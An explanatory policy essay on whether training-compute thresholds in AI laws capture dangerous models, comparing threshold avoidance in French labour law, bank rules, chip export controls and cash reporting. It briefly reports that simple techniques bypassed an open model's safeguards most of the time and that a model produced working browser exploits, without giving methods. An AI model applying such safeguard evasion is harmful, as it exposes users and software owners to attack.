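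When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. It released the weights two weeks later. A developer can therefore stay under a threshold without trying to evade it and still produce a dangerous ability by accident.

### From test scores to actual harm

A model with a lower score isn't always less dangerous, because attackers can't freely use the strongest models. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, ban a customer or withdraw it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time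 in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models.

Open models are also cheaper to use. One full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and would have cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4 Pro at its developer's prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek-V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5, although more attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

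The most realistic published test concerns the period after programmers release a security fix but before users install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input and for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome. The model could use the fixes to locate the flaws, but real attackers can read them too, so this help does not make the test unrealistic.

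Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts that such results lead to disaster. Lambert argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. On this view, releasing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing risks without creating a new kind of danger. A wave of critical software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely keeps to this position but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what is coming. Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker must still get victims to encounter it. The October disclosures do not settle the question, because many came from people looking for flaws to fix, and a count of known flaws does not show how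 many attacks involved open models.

### Models trained on biological sequences

Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower line of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. The order did not explain the figure, but a lower line makes sense because a biological model uses its entire training run on these sequences, while a general model trains mostly on text unrelated to biology. If biological sequences took up 0.1% of a general model's 10^26-operation training run, they would account for 10^23 operations.

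A line at 10^26 FLOP would also have covered no biological model that existed then. One of the largest, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM, had 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which implies around 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The order's line for biological models was therefore near the top of that field, much as the 10^26 line was for general models.

The two kinds of model also create different dangers, so testing for one danger gives little information about the other. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that chatbots could help less skilled people do harm that experts can already do, while biological design tools could let experts do worse harm than before.

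Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, shows how such models have grown. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 22 times the order's line, though the order was no longer in force, and less than a quarter of the EU's line of 10^25. Even a much larger version would probably fall outside the EU and state laws, because they apply to models with general abilities.

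Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and found that it performed poorly on them. But in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory.

Researchers dispute how much this implies about viruses that infect people. The experiment shows that a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP can help design a working virus, but the team had expert knowledge, a simple and well-studied virus to start from, and a laboratory where it could discard the designs that failed. Leaving dangerous data out of training is less reliable when the weights are public, since others can train the model further. A decisive test would mean making a dangerous design to see whether it worked, which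 no responsible evaluator would do, so the evidence for the 10^23 line will probably stay indirect.

General models below the thresholds have had little public testing in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and that the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its result doesn't show how much harm they could do.

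### The case for catching only the most expensive models

Supporters of high thresholds can accept most of this evidence. They argue that the most dangerous abilities at any given time appear first in the most expensive models. On their view, a threshold that covers only those models still lets governments learn of each new danger early, and people have time to prepare before cheaper models reach the same level.

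Mythos Preview is the best example of how the lag between closed and open models can help defenders. Anthropic first gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The weights of GLM-5.3, the first open model roughly as capable, appeared less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time, defenders could repair many flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with the open model. AISI also sees the lag as time to prepare.

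But a lag of four to seven months leaves little time for anything except fixing software. California reviews its threshold once a year, so an ability that first appears in a covered model just after one review could be available in an uncovered model before the next review. The Firefox test shows that even software fixes can take too long to reach users.

A lower threshold would give more time. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, a new model could match the current frontier model with 3.5 times less training compute after about six and a half months, and with a tenth of the compute after a year. A threshold at a tenth of the frontier model's compute would therefore cover every model with a new ability for about a year, unless distillation or better post-training shortened that time.

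The argument also assumes that the most capable models are above the line. For general models, this is probably still true of Europe's line but doubtful for California's, given Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models. The assumption is false for biological design, where even the models trained with the most compute used a small fraction of what general ones use. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to address part of that problem.

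A warning would not be enough if the danger were sufficiently severe. *The Closing Window* considers existing models not catastrophically dangerous, but argues that governments would have to prevent anyone from training a model that was. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, and nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. A threshold meant to prevent such a model would also have to account for further training, and GLM-5.3's gains show how hard that threshold would be to set.

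### New dangers and familiar ones

On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was no more capable in August 2026 than GPT-5.5 was in April. Whether a threshold has failed if it doesn't cover a model like GLM-5.3 depends on what the threshold is for.

The EU's presumption is mainly about new dangers, since its standard rises as the most advanced models improve. GLM-5.3 was at 160 when the leaders were at 171, so it would not clearly meet that standard in cybersecurity, however useful it might be to a criminal.

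California's law is less tied to the frontier because it addresses catastrophic harm, which is just as serious after better models appear. In practice, though, its compute threshold has much the same effect, since it covers the largest models but leaves out later ones that reach the same abilities with less compute.

An old ability can also create a new danger when more people get access to it. GPT-5.5 runs on computers that OpenAI controls, behind safeguards that the company can improve. Anyone with suitable hardware can run GLM-5.3 privately, at lower cost and without supervision. But defenders can use the same open model, and some of the flaws it could have exploited in April have since been fixed. The added danger is what attackers gain from wider access minus what defenders have fixed in the meantime, and no published test measures it.

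## How firms have behaved at thresholds in other fields

AI laws are too new to show how developers respond to a threshold, but firms in other fields have faced numerical thresholds for decades. Economists have measured "bunching", a pile-up of firms just below a threshold, among employers and banks. The evidence for computer chips, computers and cash deposits comes mainly from how governments rewrote their rules.

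### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must set up a works council (an elected body of staff representatives) and a health and safety committee, and share profits with their workers. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, put the direct costs at tens of thousands of euros for a typical firm.

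*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French tax records from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the records showed more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer than expected between 50 and about 58. From the size of this distortion, the paper estimates that the duties that begin at 50 employees were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed saving. Hiring the 50th employee therefore added a cost of about a fifth of an average worker's pay.

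Those estimates relied on the employee counts that firms declared on their tax forms. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) instead counted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of the firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees declared too few, and the share jumped to about 70% once firms actually had 50.

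This under-reporting helped firms avoid their duties. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number of employees passed 49, but hardly changed when the real number did. Tax inspectors had little reason to check the declared number, and unions often had no other public source. The firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others, so most of the apparent restraint in growth was due to false reporting.

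More recent data show a similar pattern. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found 1,213 firms with 49 employees and only 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns. They found no marked spike in the social security data, but they did find a modest excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees, averaging about 4,400 a year, which may mean the threshold discourages some growth well before 50.

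They found no sign that firms were splitting into subsidiaries to stay small. One likely reason is that a French court can treat related companies as a single "economic and social unit" and count their employees together.

Training compute resembles the headcount on the tax form, because the developer calculates it and outsiders can rarely check it. A cluster of models reported just below a threshold could therefore reflect smaller training runs or false figures. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because France had thousands of firms near its threshold, while an AI regulator has perhaps a few dozen models and can examine each one closely.

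### Banks approaching an asset threshold

The Dodd–Frank Act, passed in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, added rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) lists examinations by the federal consumer bureau, annual stress tests and a cap on the fees banks earn on debit card payments. Fee revenue at the banks covered by the cap fell by about 52%, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, which is critical of such thresholds.

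Banks just below a Dodd–Frank size threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly, according to *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018). *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks first slowed their growth by taking in fewer new deposits, then passed the $10 billion threshold by buying other banks. Only three of the 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015 were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The rules stop a holding company from dividing its business among several smaller banks to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold.

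Researchers can also use bunching to estimate what regulation costs. A bank that holds back its growth to stay below a threshold must expect the new duties to cost more than the growth is worth, as *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) explains for an older threshold of $250 million. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) applied similar reasoning to Dodd–Frank and found that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks reported.

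The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports a cost of about $4 million a year for a bank just above a second threshold, at $50 billion. Only about $1 million of that, or 0.002% of such a bank's assets, came from crossing $50 billion. Even a very small cost can therefore cause bunching below a threshold if a firm can put off growing at little expense.

In 2019, regulators removed the threshold at $50 billion and added others, including at $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed found less bunching below $50 billion afterwards, and roughly twice as many banks growing past it. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, where stress tests and liquidity rules now began. The bunching was weaker below $250 billion, where the rules mostly tightened existing duties. Because the bunching moved with the rules, regulation is a much more likely cause than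 chance.

Banks can wait below a threshold because their assets grow gradually and their customers may not notice a pause. An AI developer that holds back a larger model for a year could fall well behind its competitors. But a developer can train one model above a threshold and the next below it, while a bank has only one size at a time.

### Chips designed to fit an export rule

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached limits for both computing performance and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* describes it as virtually the same chip with its interconnect speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version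 of the newer H100.

Nvidia did this openly. It told AI Business that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* reported that roughly $400 million of sales in China were at stake in a single quarter, which gave the company a strong reason to act quickly.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the chips were legal but the US government believed they could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

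The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect limit and adding a measure of performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) designed the measure to prevent future workarounds. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) describes it as an effort to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

The 2023 rule restricts any chip with a performance score of at least 1,600 and a density (score divided by area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92, so it would still apply if Nvidia divided an A100 into three equal chips. The A100 scores 4,992 and has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. Each of the three chips would score 1,664, far below the main limit of 4,800, but would have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0. Four equal chips would each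 score 1,248 and fall outside the rule, but connecting more and weaker chips makes a system slower and more expensive.

On October 23, 2023, the US government told Nvidia that the new export controls already applied to several of its chips, including the A800 and H800 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 for about a year. Rhodium Group interpreted the new rule as a signal that designing chips to fit the limits was no longer worthwhile (*All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls*, 2023). Nvidia still designed another chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits, and sold it in China until the government began requiring a licence in April 2025.

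Nvidia could comply by weakening one feature and leaving the chip's computing speed unchanged, whereas a developer that cuts training compute usually weakens the whole model. Distillation is a closer parallel to Nvidia's case because the EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher model.

### Computers that buyers could link together

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. By the early 1990s, the US government rated each computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It set the supercomputer threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

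From 1996, US exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, largely because ordinary computers had become so fast. A fixed limit on speed covered more and more ordinary machines, which is the opposite of the ageing described earlier for AI.

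In December 2000, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines to exceed the limit. In 1994, NASA researchers had already connected 16 ordinary processors into a cheap system called Beowulf, which could divide a calculation among them.

Ten linked 6,000-MTOPS machines had a theoretical total of 60,000 MTOPS, though none of them needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit. Their useful speed depended on the task, because some calculations divide into nearly independent parts, while in others the machines spend much of their time waiting for one another's results.

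Like linked computers, a set of specialised AI models is weaker on tasks that are hard to divide, but the comparison is otherwise imperfect. Linked computers can all work on one program, such as training one large model, and that model's training compute still counts in full. Governments also had little hope of tracking millions of ordinary computers, while few companies can train even one model with close to 10^25 FLOP.

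### Cash deposits below $10,000

Under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Customers could avoid a report by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. Courts disagreed about whether this was a crime, because the duty to report fell on the bank. In 1986, Congress made it an offence to split transactions to evade the report, a practice known as structuring. The offence can apply even if the customer earned the money legally.

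A gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, lost $160,000 at a casino in Reno. He returned with $100,000 in cash, but learned that the casino would have to report a payment above $10,000. The casino then provided a limousine, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid reporting, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew it was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

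The broad offence also harmed people whose money was legal. The Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in 2017 that the money came from legal sources in about 91% of a sample of 278 structuring investigations. Many of the people affected ran small businesses that handled a lot of cash. Congress restricted seizures in structuring cases in 2019.

Developers have less reason to split a training run than depositors have to split a deposit, because ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, while a split training run loses much of its value. Developers' motives would also be harder to prove. Someone who makes ten deposits of $9,000 on consecutive days may have no innocent explanation, but a developer that trains a smaller model can almost always point to lower running costs. An anti-avoidance clause in an AI law would face the same difficulty in proving motive.

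### What made firms respond strongly

Firms had the most reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it added a large burden, staying below it was cheap, and regulators had to judge firms' actions by their form rather than their substance. The table compares the five cases on these points.

| Case | Burden above the threshold | Cost of staying below | Power to look past the form | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
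| French firms | Moderate | Very low for firms that misreported | Weak in practice | Widespread under-reporting, little real restraint |
| American banks | Moderate | Low for a short time | Strong for banks with one owner | Slower growth, then a jump past the threshold |
| Nvidia's chips | Loss of sales unless the government granted a licence | Low | Weak until the rule changed | New chips within months |
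| Linked computers | Licence needed | Low for work that divided easily | Weak | Controls lost much of their effect |
| Cash deposits | A report to the government | Almost none | Weak until 1986 | Splitting, which Congress then made a crime |

People and firms have avoided thresholds even when crossing them cost little, because avoidance was so easy. A report to the government costs a bank customer nothing directly, and the $50 billion threshold cost banks only about $1 million a year. AI laws differ most in how far they let regulators cover models that formally fall below a threshold. The European Commission can designate a capable model below its threshold, but California has no such power.

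### What staying below would cost an AI developer

A developer gains from staying below a threshold if

K > V + p × F

where K is the cost of complying and V is the value of the capability it gives up, minus the money it saves on training. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught (p) times the fine and other losses that would follow (F). If the developer simply trains a smaller model and reports it honestly, it has broken no rule and the last term is zero.

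Published estimates suggest that K is small for a duty to publish information. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used language models to estimate that complying with New York's RAISE Act, as written before its amendment, would take a company between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year, or about $210,000 to $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. The duties for models with systemic risk probably cost more because they include testing and security.

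V is harder to estimate, but the scaling law gives a rough figure. Suppose a developer planned a model x times larger in compute than the threshold, and chose that size because the last dollar spent on compute would earn back exactly one dollar. Suppose also that the model's value falls in proportion to its reducible loss, which the Chinchilla formula makes proportional to compute to the power −0.178. The net cost of cutting the model down to the threshold is then

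V = T × [(x^0.178 − 1)/0.178 − (1 − 1/x)]

where T is the cost of the planned training run. The first part in the brackets is the lost value and the second is the saving on compute. At the chip price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million.

| Planned compute, relative to the threshold | Rise in reducible loss after the cut | Net cost at the EU threshold (10^25) | Net cost at the California threshold (10^26) |
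|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.7% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 1.2 times | 3.3% | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1.5 times | 7.5% | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 2 times | 13% | $5 million | $53 million |
| 5 times | 33% | $60 million | $600 million |
| 10 times | 51% | $220 million | $2.2 billion |

Trimming a model to the threshold has little net cost for a developer that would only just exceed it, because the developer gives up little of value and saves nearly as much on compute. The net cost rises steeply for models planned further above the threshold. If complying costs $560,000, a developer would gain from trimming a model to California's threshold only if it had planned to exceed it by less than about 10%. If complying with the EU's rules cost $4 million, the yearly compliance cost for a bank with just over $50 billion in assets, trimming would be worthwhile for models planned at up to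 about 1.85 × 10^25 FLOP. French tax records show a similar pattern, with the missing firms concentrated just above the threshold.

These figures are only illustrations, because a model's value may not follow its loss so closely. Customers often prefer the best model available, so a small drop in quality could cost far more than the formula suggests. Distillation or better data would reduce V by recovering some of the lost capability cheaply. The published estimates of compliance costs also leave out any delay or loss of secrecy. Regulators should still be cautious about companies' claims of high costs, because banks reported costs far above those their behaviour implied.

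A company that already has one model above California's threshold needs a safety framework anyway, so it gains less by keeping another model below the threshold.

False reporting involves a different trade-off, because the developer keeps the full capability and V is zero. If the chance of detection is 10%, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation amounts to an expected penalty of $100,000, less than Rinehart's lowest estimate of the cost of compliance. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models much more, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An AI company would also risk its reputation and its contracts, and any employee who had worked on the training run could expose it, whereas French employers who left a few workers off a tax form faced little of this risk.

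### A duty to publish compared with a limit on training

Obeying a law that forbids training above the threshold would cost a developer far more than obeying a duty to publish a safety framework, because it would have to give up the larger model rather than just disclose how it manages risk. For a developer that had planned a run of 10^26 FLOP, a cap at 10^25 would cost about $220 million by the same formula, roughly 400 to 1,000 times the estimated cost of the disclosure duties.

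A firm that trained a smaller model would then be complying with the rule, not evading it. Firms would be tempted to evade it by hiding computation, dividing it among models that the law counts separately, or distilling from an existing larger model.

Of these cases, the chip controls are the most like a cap on training, because they threatened to end Nvidia's sales of its best products in a large market. Nvidia brought out a compliant chip within months, then designed another when the rules changed. A government that capped training should expect similar effort from AI developers, even if few or none of them try to avoid today's disclosure laws.

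## Which changes to the rules would close the gaps

Proposals for fixing compute thresholds range from counting compute more carefully to regulating companies instead of models. Which proposals make sense depends on what a threshold is for, and researchers disagree about that.

### The dispute over what a threshold is for

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to decide which safeguards each model needs. They accept a crude measure because the duties it triggers are limited: notifying the government, testing the model, and taking precautions that the developer can drop if the tests find little danger. The EU already filters online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society.

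Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed number to work. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also pointed out in 2024 that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, because it correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. But they expect these links to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust the thresholds. They also argue that developers can calculate compute before training, but can test capabilities only once a model exists.

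Hooker's argument also applies to filters, because a filter fails if dangerous models fall below its threshold. But Hooker grants that operation counts can be compared across different hardware, and would keep compute in an index that also includes tests for particular dangers. Both sides therefore reject compute as the only basis for choosing safeguards, but they disagree about whether compute alone should determine which models get any scrutiny.

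Later evidence supports Hooker's argument about stability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that frontier models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so that pattern is a poor guide to where California should set its threshold. Heim and Koessler still have the better practical argument, because nobody has found another measure that developers can calculate as early and as cheaply.

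Heim and Koessler recommend training compute only as a first check. That fits the EU's law better than California's or New York's, because the European Commission can designate a model below the law's threshold. In the two states, the compute threshold is the final test of whether a model is covered.

### Counting the teacher's compute

A law could close the distillation route by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes this as part of a broader rule that developers should count everything they spend on building a model. In the paper's example, DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 but left out the costs of an R1 model that V3 had learned from.

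The main drawback of counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total is that the rules would then cover some very weak models. A student with 1.5 billion parameters would be assigned all of its teacher's compute, however little it had learned. Regulators would also have to avoid counting the same compute twice when models build on one another, as DeepSeek's do.

Casper and colleagues would not count models and data that anyone can download for free, because their origins are often hard to trace and everyone else has access to them. A company could therefore distil another company's open-weight model without counting that model. The exemption might not apply to a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months, to stop the developer from publishing a partly finished model and then leaving it out of the count.

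Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a simpler rule that would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The regulator would not have to divide the teacher's compute among its students. Alternatively, they suggest lowering the threshold for distilled and other reused models to match the compute that reuse saves, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP and an American threshold of 10^26 to 10^25.

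They based the tenfold figure on several kinds of evidence. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In reinforcement learning, one student with several expert teachers needed 9.58 times fewer training steps than a model trained from scratch. Another technique cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better. In their direct comparison of distilled and ordinary language models, the saving was only a factor of 2.5.

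Newer experiments do not support a single figure for the saving. It ranged from nothing, in Busbridge's tests and some of Liu's, to fiftyfold, when Liu's student model learned from a further-trained copy of itself, depending on the method and the amount of compute.

The table applies Pistillo and Villalobos's two proposals and a full count to four distilled models. The totals for the Llama models leave out the compute used to produce Behemoth's output probabilities.

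| Model | Its own total (FLOP) | EU threshold lowered to 10^24 | Covered because its teacher is above 10^25 | Total including the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.05 × 10^24 | Just above | Unclear, as GPT-4o's compute is secret | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student | 3.5 × 10^24 | Above | No | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | Above | Yes | At least 5.4 × 10^25 |
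| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | Above | Yes | At least 5.6 × 10^25 |

The lower threshold would cover all four models, including phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was never near the frontier. It would also be hard to limit to distilled models, because many new models have learned from another model's output, if only from ordinary web pages that contain it.

A rule covering models distilled from large teachers is more precise. It would cover Maverick and Scout, whose developer had a much larger model of its own. It would work badly when the teacher belongs to another company that keeps its training compute secret, so a practical version might cover only students whose teachers belong to the developer or its partners. It would also need a lower limit, such as the minimum cost in New York's removed clause, to exclude trivial students.

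### Adding up stages, affiliates and products

The EU, California and New York already count later stages of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler oppose this, arguing that scaling laws describe only pre-training, that later training adds little to the total, and that constant recounting would be a burden because other companies fine-tune the same model many times. The argument that later training adds little has weakened since then, because DeepSeek appears to have spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training.

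Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise, in which fine-tuning counts only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wanted the smallest amount that reliably improves a model. In the Chinchilla data, loss varied by about 1% (one standard deviation), so they looked for a fall of 2%, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. Assuming that loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, they calculated the necessary increase in compute as

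0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

Pistillo and Villalobos wrongly applied the exponent to the total loss, when an exponent of that size describes only the reducible part. With the Chinchilla constants used earlier, adding 15% more compute to a 10^25 FLOP model would lower its total loss by only about 0.12%. Lowering it by 2% would take roughly 18 times the compute.

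Evidence from actual post-training suggests that 15% is too lenient, although the preceding evidence might suggest that it is too strict. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student took about 0.04% of the compute used to train its base model, and made it a strong reasoner. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench through post-training alone. A general scaling law cannot predict such gains, because they come from carefully chosen training tasks rather than additional ordinary text.

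Adopting the 15% rule now would also weaken existing laws. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 1.2 × 10^24, the model would be above the EU's threshold today but below it under the proposal, because the addition is only 13%. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the rule mainly for Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They also wanted to spare the many people who adapt open models (Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama by the end of 2024), but California's definition of a frontier developer already spares those people.

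Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, to stop developers from evading a threshold by shifting computation from training to use. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. But inference compute can change with every question, and the user of an open-weight model chooses it, so a model could move above and below the threshold without its developer knowing.

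Adding up compute across related companies is easier to justify. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer, so two companies could not stay under a threshold by dividing a project between them by contract. New York's "acting in concert" wording has a similar effect, and similar rules seem to have discouraged French employers and American banks from splitting up. The rule would add little burden, since most developers have no such partners, but it would not cover companies that cooperate without a formal agreement.

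Adding up the training compute of all the models in a product would stop developers from evading the threshold with several specialised models, but it could also cover products with no dangerous part. Many commercial products pass a request through several models, for example to recognise speech, search documents and write a reply, and their combined compute could exceed the threshold. A narrower rule could add up the compute only for models that share a starting model or that the developer trained to work together. It would not cover separately trained models that a user combines later, but the experiments with specialised models suggest that such sets are poor substitutes for a large general model.

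### Accounting rules that are harder to exploit

How much these changes achieve depends on whose counting rules are used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published guidance in 2024 that leaves discarded versions of a model and repeated calculations out of the count. Casper and colleagues would include both, because they argue that excluding them would let developers omit large parts of their work.

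Their approach would raise some totals considerably, since most of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and unreleased models. A government that adopted it without raising the threshold would cover many more models. The government would also have to decide which experiments belonged to which model. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, and would require developers to file an auditable, itemised report explaining every estimate and exemption.

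One exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work. But developers could label ordinary improvements as safety work to qualify, so they would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable.

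Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duties. Generating text with a model takes a lot of computation but may cost less than paying people to write it, so a developer could lower one measure by raising the other. Under SB 53, by contrast, most requirements apply only if a model exceeds the compute threshold and its developer exceeds the revenue threshold, so a company can avoid them by staying below either (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

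Someone would also have to check the reports. California has recently passed two laws that could help, according to the state's governor. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### Lowering the threshold

The most direct way to update an ageing threshold is to lower it. On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure Anthropic recommends for large developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies and strengthen enforcement.

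Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks considered some of its ideas reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

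The objection is sound on cost. At the chip price used earlier, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The price will probably keep falling, since Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that compute per dollar doubles about every two years. But adding a test of company size would address most of the objection. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue test, a small company above a 10^25 threshold would have only the lighter duties.

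Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would also give regulators more work. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a middle forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, so the change would roughly double the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning warn that growth in the number of models could strain governments' capacity. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 figure is too high, in which case the increase would be larger.

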